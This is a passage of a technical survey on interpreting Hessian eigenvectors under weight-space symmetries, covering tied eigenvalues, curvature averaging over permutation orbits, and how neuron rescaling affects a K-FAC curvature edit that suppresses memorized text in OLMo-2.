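$$H(P\theta)=P\,H(\theta)\,P^\top .$$

As with any orthogonal symmetry, the eigenvalues stay the same and each eigenvector $v$ becomes $Pv$. If an eigenvector groups units 4 and 9, and the permutation moves them to positions 17 and 2, the new eigenvector groups units 17 and 2, which respond to the same inputs and affect the output in the same way as the original pair did. For a single network this change is harmless because the numbering was arbitrary.

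### Comparing groups across training runs

The numbering of the units matters when a researcher retrains the network from another random seed and checks whether the same group appears. Suppose both runs learn the same four units and group the same two, but one run stores that pair in positions 1 and 2 and the other in positions 3 and 4. The eigenvectors are proportional to $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, so their cosine is 0. The groups are identical, but the researcher has to match the units between runs to see this.

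*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) matches hidden units across runs to compare their weights. Each unit gets a signature, which is a list of its incoming and outgoing weights. The Hungarian method, an assignment algorithm, pairs each run's units with a set of average signatures to minimize the total squared distance. The procedure then recomputes the averages and repeats the matching. The resulting permutation could also reorder the rows and columns of a Hessian.

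The matching algorithm always returns a pairing, even if the two runs learned different units. The signatures also depend on scale, so rescaling a ReLU unit can change its match.

No published study seems to compare Hessian eigenvectors across seeds both with and without matching. The closest evidence comes from *Dissecting Hessian* (2020), in which Wu, Wu and colleagues compared the Hessians of single layers in image classifiers. They trained five models from independent initialisations for each of ten variants of standard architectures. They measured the overlap between two subspaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 1 if the subspaces coincide. Although the weights of separate runs are usually nearly orthogonal, the spaces spanned by the top eigenvectors overlapped strongly. The overlap peaked when the number of eigenvectors was close to $m$, the number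 of units the layer feeds.

Their explanation suggests that this agreement reveals little about groups of units. As in K-FAC, they approximate the layer's Hessian by a Kronecker product. Its factors are an output matrix and the average of $xx^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input. Inputs that come from a ReLU are never negative, so their average $\bar x$ dominates the second matrix. In their fully connected layers, the squared cosine between $\bar x$ and that matrix's top eigenvector averaged 0.997. Each top eigenvector of the layer's Hessian is therefore roughly $u_i\otimes\bar x$, where $u_i$ is a pattern over the $m$ output units. The patterns $u_i$ can differ greatly between runs, but $m$ of them always span every possible pattern. The agreement between runs therefore comes from the average input, which is combined equally with every output unit.

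In this approximation, permuting the layer's output units leaves the $m$-dimensional space unchanged, but permuting its inputs changes it. If the average input is $(1,2,3)$ in one run and $(3,2,1)$ in a permuted copy of the same network, the overlap is $(10/14)^2$, or about 0.51. Matching the input units raises it to 1. An unmatched comparison can thus show substantial overlap and still understate how similar two networks are. Wu and colleagues add that their simple explanation fails for early layers of deeper networks, and that the overlap weakens with batch normalisation, which removes the average from a layer's inputs.

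Units keep their positions during a single run, so checkpoints can be compared without matching units. Bao, Bietti and colleagues found in *Hessian Inertia in Neural Networks* that the top eigenvectors tend not to move much during training. This makes them a more stable way to describe one run, but another run could settle on different eigenvectors.

### Three units and a tie

Matching fixes the order of the entries, but it cannot choose an eigenvector when two eigenvalues are equal. Take three hidden units that each copy one input, with outgoing weights $\theta_1,\theta_2,\theta_3$, so that the output is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\theta_3x_3$. The inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has correlation 0.5. For half the mean squared error, the Hessian for the outgoing weights is

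$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.5\\0.5&1&0.5\\0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $(1,1,1)$, which changes all three weights equally, has eigenvalue 2. Every vector whose entries sum to zero has eigenvalue 0.5, and these vectors form a plane.

A program asked for two perpendicular eigenvectors from this plane might return $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,1,-2)$. A researcher would then report one mechanism that contrasts units 1 and 2, and another that contrasts both with unit 3. The program could equally have returned $(0,1,-1)$ and $(-2,1,1)$, which also satisfy the eigenvector equation exactly but contrast unit 2 with unit 3, and both with unit 1.

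No rule based on $H$ alone can pick out particular axes in the plane. Moving unit 1 to position 2, unit 2 to position 3 and unit 3 to position 1 leaves $H$ unchanged but rotates the plane by 120 degrees. This rotation doesn't map any line in the plane, or any pair of perpendicular lines, to itself. A rule that picked out axes would therefore have to give different answers for the same matrix.

The plane itself is well defined. Its projector, the matrix that sends any vector to the nearest point of the plane, is

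$$\Pi=u_1u_1^\top+u_2u_2^\top=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

for every pair of perpendicular unit vectors $u_1,u_2$ in the plane. Its diagonal gives each unit the same share, two thirds. When eigenvalues repeat, then, the thing to report is the eigenspace or its projector, and any story about the separate eigenvectors is an artefact of the software.

Exact ties are rare in measured data, but near ties cause almost the same problem. If the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.51 instead of 0.5, the double eigenvalue splits into 0.490 and about 0.503, and the eigenvector for 0.490 is $(1,-1,0)$. If the correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 0.51 instead, that eigenvector is $(0,1,-1)$. With 10,000 Gaussian examples, the average product of two such inputs has a standard error of about 0.011, so sampling noise alone could determine which units appear to belong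 together.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports this problem for covariance matrices of trained weights. It compared two separate groups of 30 networks and could measure only the most important eigenvectors with reasonable accuracy. It could not determine one pair of eigenvectors individually, but the plane they spanned was relatively stable. The same precaution makes sense for Hessians, which means comparing the projectors for whole clusters of close eigenvalues and separating the clusters at clear gaps.

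### Points that a symmetry leaves in place

Some repeated eigenvalues and preferred subspaces come from weight symmetries. Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, studies mirror symmetries, which reverse some directions in weight space and leave the perpendicular ones alone. Swapping two hidden units is an example. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ list the weights of the two units, the swap reverses $\alpha-\beta$ and preserves $\alpha+\beta$. The weights lie on the mirror when the two units are identical ($\alpha=\beta$).

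Ziyin proves that, at weights that a reflection $R$ leaves unchanged, the eigenvectors of the Hessian $H$ can be chosen so that $R$ either reverses or preserves each one. The congruence rule gives $RHR=H$ at these weights, or $RH=HR$. If $Rv=\pm v$, then $R(Hv)=\pm Hv$ with the same sign, so $H$ never mixes the two kinds of direction. For two identical units, one family of eigenvectors changes both units in the same way and the other changes them in opposite ways. If the reflection reverses only one direction, that direction is an eigenvector.

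This result holds for subspaces, but it does not always determine individual eigenvectors. Ziyin's example is a two-layer tanh network with one input $x$, one target $y$ and all weights at zero. The Hessian splits into one block per hidden unit, with eigenvectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and eigenvalues $-xy$ and $xy$. Ziyin remarks that symmetry therefore identifies all the Hessian's eigenvectors for an arbitrarily wide network. But with $d$ hidden units, each of these eigenvalues occurs $d$ times, so rotating the eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue gives equally valid ones that can spread over many units. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives Ziyin's theorem from a more general one and states it in terms of subspaces that the Hessian preserves, which avoids this problem.

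The Fisher matrix can disagree with the Hessian when two units have identical weights. Swapping the units reverses some directions in weight space, and the gradient for each example has no component in those directions, so the Fisher matrix is zero along them. The Hessian can be nonzero along them, and away from a perfect fit it may even be negative, in which case the loss falls as the units' weights move apart.

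The theorem applies to a trained network when training ends on a mirror. Ziyin shows that a strong enough penalty on the squared weights puts every minimum on a mirror, and that the noise of stochastic gradient descent can keep the weights there even without a penalty. If a network's hidden units all differ, permutation symmetry gives no such division.

### Ties without a weight symmetry

The three-unit network has a repeated eigenvalue because every pair of inputs in its data has the same correlation. No weight symmetry accounts for the repetition. Permuting the hidden units changes which unit copies which input, so the permuted weights are a different point in weight space.

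Ties like this one fit Arjevani's account of Hessian spectra, which rests on invariances of the Hessian: invertible matrices $g$ with $g^\top Hg=H$. Weight symmetries that leave a point in place supply some of these matrices, but often far from all. The simplest illustration is not a network at all:

$$q(v)=v_1v_2+v_1v_3+v_2v_3 .$$

Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere at every point. Permuting the coordinates leaves this matrix unchanged, and its eigenvalues are 2, $-1$ and $-1$. The eigenvalue $-1$ is therefore repeated even at $(3,1,2)$, where we would expect no repeated eigenvalue from the symmetry of the point, because only the trivial permutation leaves it fixed.

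Hessian eigenvalues also repeat in a small ReLU classifier with two hidden layers of two units, which separates Gaussian clusters centred at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. Arjevani considers a family of optimal weights in which two entries of the middle matrix, $a_{12}$ and $a_{21}$, can vary. For typical values of these entries, no permutation or positive rescaling of the hidden units leaves the weights unchanged. But when the final layer has no bias, the Hessian has a group of 16 invariances, and its six nonzero eigenvalues come in three pairs.

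One of these invariances exchanges the two columns of any change to the first weight matrix. The first layer depends only on the sum $x_1+x_2$, and exchanging $x_1$ and $x_2$ doesn't change the data distribution, so a change to the weights on $x_1$ affects the average loss as much as the same change to the weights on $x_2$. The Hessian is also invariant under another transformation of weight changes, although applying that transformation to the weights themselves would exchange $a_{12}$ and $a_{21}$ and so give a different point in weight space.

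Restoring the final bias splits two of the three pairs, leaving one pair and four single eigenvalues. Each single eigenvalue has its own eigenvector, so a researcher who saw only the full network would see no sign that these directions belonged to pairs in the network without that bias.

Larger networks can have much larger eigenspaces. Arjevani studies a network with two hidden layers of width $d\ge4$ that learns the sum of the ReLUs of its $d$ inputs, and derives eigenvalues that repeat $(d-1)(d-2)/2$ and $d(d-3)/2$ times at a family of optimal weights. With ten inputs, these eigenspaces have 36 and 35 dimensions. Any set of orthogonal axes for the 36-dimensional eigenspace is an equally valid set of eigenvectors, so naming them one by one would mean naming an arbitrary choice of axes.

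These multiplicities hold under a metric that the invariances preserve. Arjevani calls the splitting of a repeated eigenvalue under a less suitable metric "spectral refraction". In a network trained on handwritten digits, eigenvalues that form narrow bands under a metric adapted to permutations of the ten classes spread into looser clusters under the default metric. Rescaling also splits the repeated eigenvalue in the three-unit example. Doubling the third unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight changes the eigenvalues from 2, 0.5 and 0.5 to about 4.64, 0.86 and 0.5. Reporting the eigenspace therefore removes the arbitrary choice of axes within it, but the eigenspace itself still depends on how the weights are scaled.

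The exact results concern small networks and idealised data, and Arjevani only outlines most of the extensions to deeper architectures. The exact results are still enough to show that a trained network's ambiguous eigenvectors cannot be identified from its weight symmetries. Identifying them requires checking the spectrum for eigenvalues that are equal or nearly equal.

### Averaging curvature over an orbit

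One could also try to remove the dependence on numbering by averaging over every numbering. *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate curvature with little compute. If the loss is the same at $w$ and $Aw$ for an orthogonal matrix $A$, then the gradient $g$ at $w$ becomes $Ag$ at $Aw$, so one gradient gives the gradients at every point of the orbit.

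Let $w^*$ be the average of all the points on the orbit, $g^*$ the gradient there and $H^*$ the Hessian there. Near $w^*$, a change in the weights produces a proportionate change in the gradient, so $A(g-g^*)\approx H^*A(w-w^*)$ for every $A$ in the group. Multiplying each side by its own transpose and averaging over the group gives

$$S_g\approx H^*S_wH^*,$$

where $S_g$ and $S_w$ are the averaged outer products of $g-g^*$ and $w-w^*$. This equation has one solution with no negative eigenvalues. Artemev and colleagues find that it is good enough in practice to treat $S_w$ as proportional to the identity, which gives the estimate $H^*\approx S_g^{1/2}$ up to a scale factor.

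Averaging saves computation by imposing structure on the Hessian. For an output matrix with 12 weights, the block of the Hessian has 144 entries. Averaging over permutations of the hidden units leaves 32 numbers to compute. If the group can also flip the signs of units, as it can in a tanh network, 16 remain, and if the inputs and outputs can be permuted too, 4 remain. But a larger group has a wider orbit, which increases the distance from $w$ to $w^*$, and the bound on the error in the relation between weights and gradients grows with the square of that distance. Artemev and colleagues prove that an intermediate choice, with permutations and sign flips, reproduces the curvature estimates behind Shampoo and Muon, two optimizers for neural networks. They tested the method on several architectures, including a small language model.

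Averaging makes the estimate less useful for interpretability, as an example with three outgoing weights shows. Suppose their gradient is $(3,2,1)$ and $g^*$ is the average, $(2,2,2)$. The difference is $(1,0,-1)$, and averaging its outer product over all six permutations gives the matrix $\Pi$ above, which is its own square root. A gradient of $(1,3,2)$ gives the same matrix. The estimate is canonical under permutation because it is the same for every numbering of the units, but it no longer contains information about which unit had the largest gradient. Each unit gets an equal share and every contrast between units gets equal curvature, whatever the network has learned.

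The average keeps information about the parts of a matrix that the group leaves unchanged. For the output weights of a classifier, it retains a full table of how the weights into one class interact with those into another, which an interpreter could reasonably use. But it cannot show that two particular hidden units in a trained network work together. Averaging over all permutations gives every hidden unit in a layer the same weights, so the point $w^*$ is not the trained network. Permuting units only within chosen sets would preserve differences between the sets, but the researcher would have to choose those sets in advance.

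## Separating memorization from reasoning by curvature in OLMo-2

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* describes an experiment on OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. Researchers at the company Goodfire used eigenvectors of the Hessian to find the low-curvature parts of a few weight matrices, then deleted them. The edited model stopped reciting most of the training text it had memorized, but did about as well as before on many reasoning tests. OLMo-2 has rescaling symmetries, so the same procedure could delete different parts from a rescaled copy that computes the same function.

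### From two small matrices to an edit

K-FAC works on one weight matrix $W$ at a time, which turns an input $a$ into an output $z=Wa$. On a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $ga^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $z$. The Fisher block for $W$ is therefore an average of Kronecker products, and K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages:

$$F_W=\mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\otimes aa^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[gg^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]=G\otimes A .$$

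For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, this replaces a block of $10^{12}$ entries with two factors with 2 million entries in total. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) use the same approximation in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* to keep separately fine-tuned skills from interfering with each other when combined in one model.

The shortcut loses information about which inputs go with which outputs. Suppose half the examples have $a=g=(1,0)$ and the other half have $a=g=(0,1)$. The true block has curvature 0.5 on $W_{11}$ and $W_{22}$ and none on the other two weights, but K-FAC gives all four weights a curvature of 0.25.

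For OLMo-2, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the OLMo training mixtures through the model, and record $a$ and $g$ at each matrix of the MLP blocks. The labels come from the model's own predictions, as the Fisher matrix requires. Averaging gives $A$ and $G$.
2. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each pair defines a component $u_iv_j^\top$, a rank-one matrix of the same size as $W$ that responds to the input pattern $v_j$ and produces the output pattern $u_i$.
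3. Write $W$ as a weighted sum of these components:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j .$$

4. Rank the pairs by $\lambda_i\mu_j$, which the researchers call curvature mass. Keep pairs from the top of the list until they hold a chosen fraction of the total mass, and set $C_{ij}$ to zero for all the others.

In the best setting for the 7B model, the fraction was 60%, and the researchers edited the gate and up matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25. The edited matrices still had full rank. The ranking does not use the coefficient $C_{ij}$, so the edit can remove a component that contributes a lot to $W$ if its mass is low.

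The edit itself needs no examples of memorized text, but Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* acknowledges that choosing the layers and the fraction required some.

### Why memorized text looks flat on average

Earlier research had linked memorization to high curvature. If a model has memorized a passage exactly, a small change to the relevant weights can stop it from reproducing the passage, so the loss on that passage rises steeply. The Goodfire edit is based on the opposite assumption, that memorized text lies in flat directions. Both can be true because the Fisher matrix averages over examples, so a direction that is steep for one passage can be flat on average.

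Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, write the average as

$$F=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}F_x ,$$

where $F_x$ is the Fisher matrix for example $x$ alone and $|D|$ is the number of examples. A direction that matters to every example keeps its full curvature in the average. A direction that matters to one example keeps only $1/|D|$ of it.

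Suppose each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 50 along its own private direction, at right angles to all the others, and a curvature of 1 along a direction they all share. In the average over all the examples, each private direction has a curvature of 0.05 and the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, so the shared direction is now 20 times as sharp as any private one.

The researchers checked this account in OLMo-2 before editing the model. They compared how strongly memorized and ordinary text activated the eigenvectors of $A$. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the bottom half of the eigenvectors responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text, while the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Across the bands in between, the difference changed steadily from one extreme to the other. The singular vectors of $W$, which depend only on the weights, separated the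 two kinds of text at some layers but did not show this ordering.

The averaging argument explains why rarely used directions are flat, but not everything in a flat direction is necessarily memorized. A precise mechanism that few inputs need would be just as flat. The researchers concede that this could be true of the arithmetic their edit damages.

### What the edit removed

The main test used passages the model could recite exactly. For Dolma, a corpus of training text, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 48. They also used 512 historical quotations and checked whether the model produced the last eight tokens of each. No method had been trained or tuned on the quotations.

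One baseline, BalancedSubnet (BSN), learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that the model does badly on a supplied list of memorized passages and well on other text. The other baseline, SVD, removes the components of a matrix with the smallest singular values, without using curvature. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and method | Exact recitation, Dolma | Exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity |
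|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B, BSN | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

The quotations column is more informative because BSN suppressed passages like those on its list but left most of the quotations intact, whereas the K-FAC edit suppressed both. Counting an output as recited if it was at least 75% correct changes the results only slightly, raising the K-FAC figures for the 7B model to 8.8% and 23.8%.

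The SVD results weaken the case that curvature is essential. In the 7B model, SVD did about as well as K-FAC on all three measures. But SVD's best setting edited layer 21, while K-FAC's edited layers 23 to 25, so this compares two tuned methods rather than two bases for the same matrices. In the 1B model, K-FAC was clearly better on quotations.

Some recitation also survives the K-FAC edit but is missed by the standard prompt. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation after the edit rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim that the edit fully removes a memory, and they expect some to return with further training.

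### From recitation to reasoning

The edit did very uneven damage to other abilities. The researchers report how much of its original accuracy the 7B model kept on several kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

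The edit affected logic and arithmetic differently even within a single benchmark, BigBench-Hard. Accuracy on Boolean expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, while accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

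The effect on factual recall varied in a similar way. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on a rare one, a company's chief executive. This fits the averaging argument, since few examples in a random sample of text would involve a rare fact.

The researchers read these results as a spectrum, with recitation at the low-curvature end and logic at the other. Evidence from the unedited model supported this reading. Arithmetic problems and factual questions activated the bottom half of the eigenvectors much as memorized text did, while the activations for logic problems were more like those for ordinary text. The researchers speculated that arithmetic resembles recitation because the model may have memorized sums outright or may calculate them with narrow, precise machinery.

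### Noisy labels in vision models

To control what an image classifier had to memorize, the researchers trained an 86-million-parameter vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the training images. The model could fit those labels only by memorizing them, but each image still had a correct label that the model might recover.

Keeping 75% of the curvature mass in the up and down matrices of the first and last layers reduced the model's agreement with the random labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share of randomly labeled images for which it gave the correct label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. SVD removed just as much memorization, but recovered fewer correct labels (58.9%) and left accuracy on new images at 67.8%.

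The researchers trained additional ViTs with weight decay values from 0.05 to 0.6. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training. The curvature basis tended to separate the two kinds of image better as weight decay increased, with a jump at around 0.3, the value in the standard recipe.

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the experiment in smaller networks, where they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a 20-layer classifier until it fitted all the labels. When they kept only the part of the first layer's weights along the top 45 or so eigenvectors, the network had nearly the best accuracy on photographs but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it was trained on. The separation is therefore not an artefact of the Kronecker approximation.

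The separation depended on the layer and the data. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and on noise images rose together as the number of eigenvectors grew, so no cut-off could separate them. In another experiment, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. The third-to-last layer separated memorized from ordinary examples well when the Fisher matrix was computed from correctly labelled images alone, but less well when it was computed from the full training set. A curvature-based group therefore depends on the dataset used to compute the curvature, even when the weights are fixed, and the stated conventions have to include that dataset.

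### Rescaling inside a gated MLP

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that K-FAC obeys the congruence rule when the units of a plain ReLU network change scale. Let the diagonal matrix $D_{\text{in}}$ hold the factors that multiply a layer's inputs, and $D_{\text{out}}$ the factors that multiply its outputs. Then

$$A\to D_{\text{in}}AD_{\text{in}},\qquad G\to D_{\text{out}}^{-1}GD_{\text{out}}^{-1}.$$

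Larger activations enlarge $A$, while larger outputs shrink $G$ because the following weights are smaller and pass back smaller gradients. The approximation adds no error here, since a fixed scale factor can be moved outside an average.

OLMo-2 has gated MLPs, so the rule needs one more application of the chain rule. What follows is a derivation from the architecture; *From Memorization to Reasoning* contains no such calculation. With input $x$ and gate activation $\phi$, the block computes

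$$h=\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x),\qquad y=W_{\text{down}}h ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Up-down rescaling multiplies row $i$ of the up matrix by $c_i$ and divides column $i$ of the down matrix by $c_i$, which leaves $y$ unchanged.

The gate and up matrices both receive $x$, which has not changed, so $A$ is the same for both. To find $G$, let $r=W_{\text{down}}^\top\,\partial L/\partial y$ be the gradient that reaches $h$. The rescaling divides $r_i$ by $c_i$. The gradients at the outputs of the two matrices are

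$$g^{\text{up}}_i=\phi\big((W_{\text{gate}}x)_i\big)\,r_i,\qquad g^{\text{gate}}_i=\phi'\big((W_{\text{gate}}x)_i\big)\,(W_{\text{up}}x)_i\,r_i .$$

In the first expression, only $r_i$ changes, so with $D=\mathrm{diag}(c_1,c_2,\dots)$ the up matrix's $G$ becomes $D^{-1}GD^{-1}$. In the second, $(W_{\text{up}}x)_i$ is multiplied by $c_i$ and $r_i$ is divided by $c_i$. These factors cancel, so the gate matrix's K-FAC block is unchanged.

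Up-down rescaling can therefore change how the edit treats three of the six matrices that the researchers edited in the 7B model. If they edited only the gate matrices, equivalent models would remain equivalent. The rescaling also leaves the eigenvectors of $A$ at the block's input unchanged, so the finding that memorized text activates the lower ones more strongly holds for every rescaled copy.

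Rescaling also leaves the edit of the up matrix unchanged if all the $c_i$ are equal, because every curvature mass in that matrix changes by the same factor and the top 60% contains the same components. Permuting the neurons only permutes the entries of the $u_i$. The edit can change when different neurons are scaled by different amounts.

### Two neurons at a 60% threshold

For example, an up matrix with two neurons and a single input direction of mean square 1 has $A=1$. If the gradients at the two neurons are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 3 and 1, each component is a single neuron's up weight, and the curvature masses are 3 and 1. Neuron 1 alone holds 75% of the total, which exceeds the 60% threshold, so the edit keeps neuron 1 and sets neuron 2's up weight to zero.

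Dividing neuron 2's up weight by 4 and multiplying its down weights by 4 leaves the function unchanged, but makes the gradient at neuron 2 four times as large and raises its curvature mass to 16. Neuron 1's mass is 3, so neuron 2 holds 84% of the total, and the edit keeps neuron 2 and deletes neuron 1.

| | Original weights | Neuron 2 rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the edit | Both neurons contribute | The same output |
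| Curvature masses | 3 and 1 | 3 and 16 |
| Share of the larger mass | 75% | 84% |
| Neuron left after the edit | 1 | 2 |

The two models computed the same function before the edit, but afterwards they have no working neuron in common. If neuron 2 helped only to recite one passage, the edit would stop the first copy from reciting it but not the second.

The reversal happens because curvature mass measures the effect of a fixed step in a weight, regardless of the weight's size. Suppose both up weights were originally 1. To second order, deleting a weight $w$ with curvature $m$ raises the average divergence between the old and new predictions by $\tfrac12 w^2m$, which is 1.5 for neuron 1 and 0.5 for neuron 2. In the rescaled copy, neuron 2 has a weight of 0.25 and a curvature of 16, so deleting it still raises the divergence by 0.5. The procedure deletes neuron 1 instead, which raises the divergence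 three times as much.

Ranking components by $C_{ij}^2\lambda_i\mu_j$ would fix this example. It wouldn't fix the problem in general, because with correlated gradients the rescaling also changes the eigenvectors, as it did in the two-unit network. Keep both up weights at 1, but let the matrix $G$ be

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad\text{which the same rescaling turns into}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&32\end{pmatrix}.$$

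The first matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the edit keeps only the top component, which is proportional to $(1,1)$. The up weights already lie along this component, so the edit does not change them.

In the rescaled copy, the top eigenvalue is about 32.5, or 96% of the total, and its eigenvector is about $(0.13,\,0.99)$. The edit changes the up weights from $(1,\,0.25)$ to about $(0.05,\,0.37)$, which is $(0.05,\,1.50)$ in the original scale. It almost removes neuron 1 and makes neuron 2 about 50% stronger, although the same edit left the other copy unchanged.

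### Normalisation gains and activation functions

Pal and Rai warn that normalisation layers break the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. A normalisation layer brings the activations at each point to a standard size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. If the layer is between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, it removes any change of scale before the outgoing weights can compensate. In the gated MLP above, only the multiplication by the gate comes between the up and down matrices, so the up-down symmetry exists whether the model normalises before or after the block.

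The position of the normalisation does matter for a second way of rewriting the model. If the gains feed directly into the gate and up matrices, one can multiply column $j$ of both matrices by the gain $\gamma_j$ and set the gain itself to 1. Researchers who study transformers often fold the gains into the next matrix like this because it simplifies the equations. The function stays the same, but the input to the two matrices is now $x_j$ where it used to be $\gamma_jx_j$. With $\Gamma=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots)$,

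$$A\to\Gamma^{-1}A\,\Gamma^{-1},$$

while $G$ stays the same. This affects the gate matrix too, which up-down rescaling could not reach.

For example, suppose a neuron reads two uncorrelated coordinates, each with a mean square of 1 after normalisation, and the gains are 3 and 1. Before folding, the ratio of the curvature masses is 9 to 1, so at a threshold of 60% the edit keeps the weight on the first coordinate and deletes the weight on the second. After folding, each weight has half the total mass, so the edit keeps both. Folding is routinely used to tidy a model before analysis, but here it would change the result.

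If the normalisation comes after the MLP block, there are no gains to fold into the gate and up matrices. Multiplying the whole up matrix by a positive constant is then a symmetry, because it only scales the block's output and the normalisation removes that scale (apart from the effect of the tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero). This rescaling is harmless to the edit because it changes every curvature mass in the matrix by the same factor.

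The ViTs have up and down matrices but no gate, so their up-down symmetry depends on the activation function between the two. ReLU would preserve the symmetry because it satisfies $\phi(cz)=c\,\phi(z)$ for positive $c$. Vision transformers usually use GELU, which does not, so the rescaling changes the function. Folding the gains can still change the edit of the up matrix if normalisation comes before the block, but it doesn't affect the edit of the down matrix, because that matrix's inputs and output gradients stay the same.

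The objection therefore applies less to the vision results than to the language results, and the effect of weight decay is easier to interpret in the vision models. In a model with a rescaling symmetry, weight decay could improve the separation just by favouring one of the rescaled weight settings that compute the same function. Without that symmetry, the decay more likely changed what the network learned.

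### Do the measured effects need a canonical basis?

A defender of the edit can reply that it works. It reduced recitation on the unseen quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%, and arguments about rescaling do not change that measurement. Someone who wants to release a version of OLMo-2 that recites less needs only a procedure that works on the weights they have, and such a procedure does not need a canonical basis.

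The reply covers less of the interpretation. Goodfire concludes that memorization has "a recognizable signature" in the curvature spectrum, wherever in the model it occurs. This claim is about where an ability ranks by curvature, and for the up matrices that ranking changes with the scale of the neurons. The claim that arithmetic depends on flat directions has the same problem to the extent that it relies on deleting components of the up matrices. The evidence from the eigenvectors of $A$ is safer, since only gain folding can affect it.

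The trained scale may not be arbitrary, though. Pal and Rai provide some evidence on this from the Laplace approximation, which uses curvature to estimate how uncertain a network should be. They trained a small ReLU network on pictures of clothing and made 20 rescaled copies that gave the same predictions. The setting for how strongly the method prefers small weights varied by a factor of 4.14 across the copies, and some of the resulting class probabilities differed by as much as 0.26.

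But the same setting barely changed when they retrained the network instead of rescaling it. Its logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.016 across retrained networks, compared with 0.356 across rescaled copies. Training seems to have reached much the same scale each time, even though the learned function differed slightly. If OLMo-2 behaves similarly, the edit could give consistent results on trained models and still fail on rescaled ones. How much the objection matters in practice would then depend partly on how balanced trained weights are.

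Pal and Rai's remedy is to move every network to a standard point on its orbit before measuring curvature. One version balances each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm, and others fix the incoming or the outgoing norm at 1. All of these versions removed the variation between rescaled copies, but they did not give identical uncertainty estimates. An editor of gated MLPs could balance the up and down weights in the same way. Given a stated convention, the result would then be the same for all copies that differ only by up-down rescaling, but a different convention could still lead the editor to delete different components.

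*From Memorization to Reasoning* does not report an edit of a rescaled model. The experiment would take little compute, because the up matrix's new $G$ is $D^{-1}GD^{-1}$, which can be calculated without running the 20 million tokens again. A researcher could draw random factors $c_i$, transform the stored matrix, find its new eigenvectors, apply the same 60% threshold, and repeat the tests of recitation and reasoning. If the edit removed recitation and preserved reasoning in every rescaled copy, the separation would be robust even though the components are not canonical. If this happened only in the original model, the explanation would have to include the scale of OLMo-2's neurons after training.

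## Finding subnetworks from loss gradients and parameter components

The OLMo-2 edit ranked the components of a weight matrix by curvature mass, which can change when neurons are rescaled. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats this freedom to rescale as the first problem to solve. It argues that networks are hard to interpret partly because many weight settings give the same function, and it looks for a description that does not depend on the setting. The researchers found one for activations, but it did little to explain language models. Later methods, several of them by the same researchers, look for directions in weight space that each matter to only a few inputs. These methods don't use eigenvectors, but they still measure lengths, which rescaling can also change.

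### Three sources of free directions

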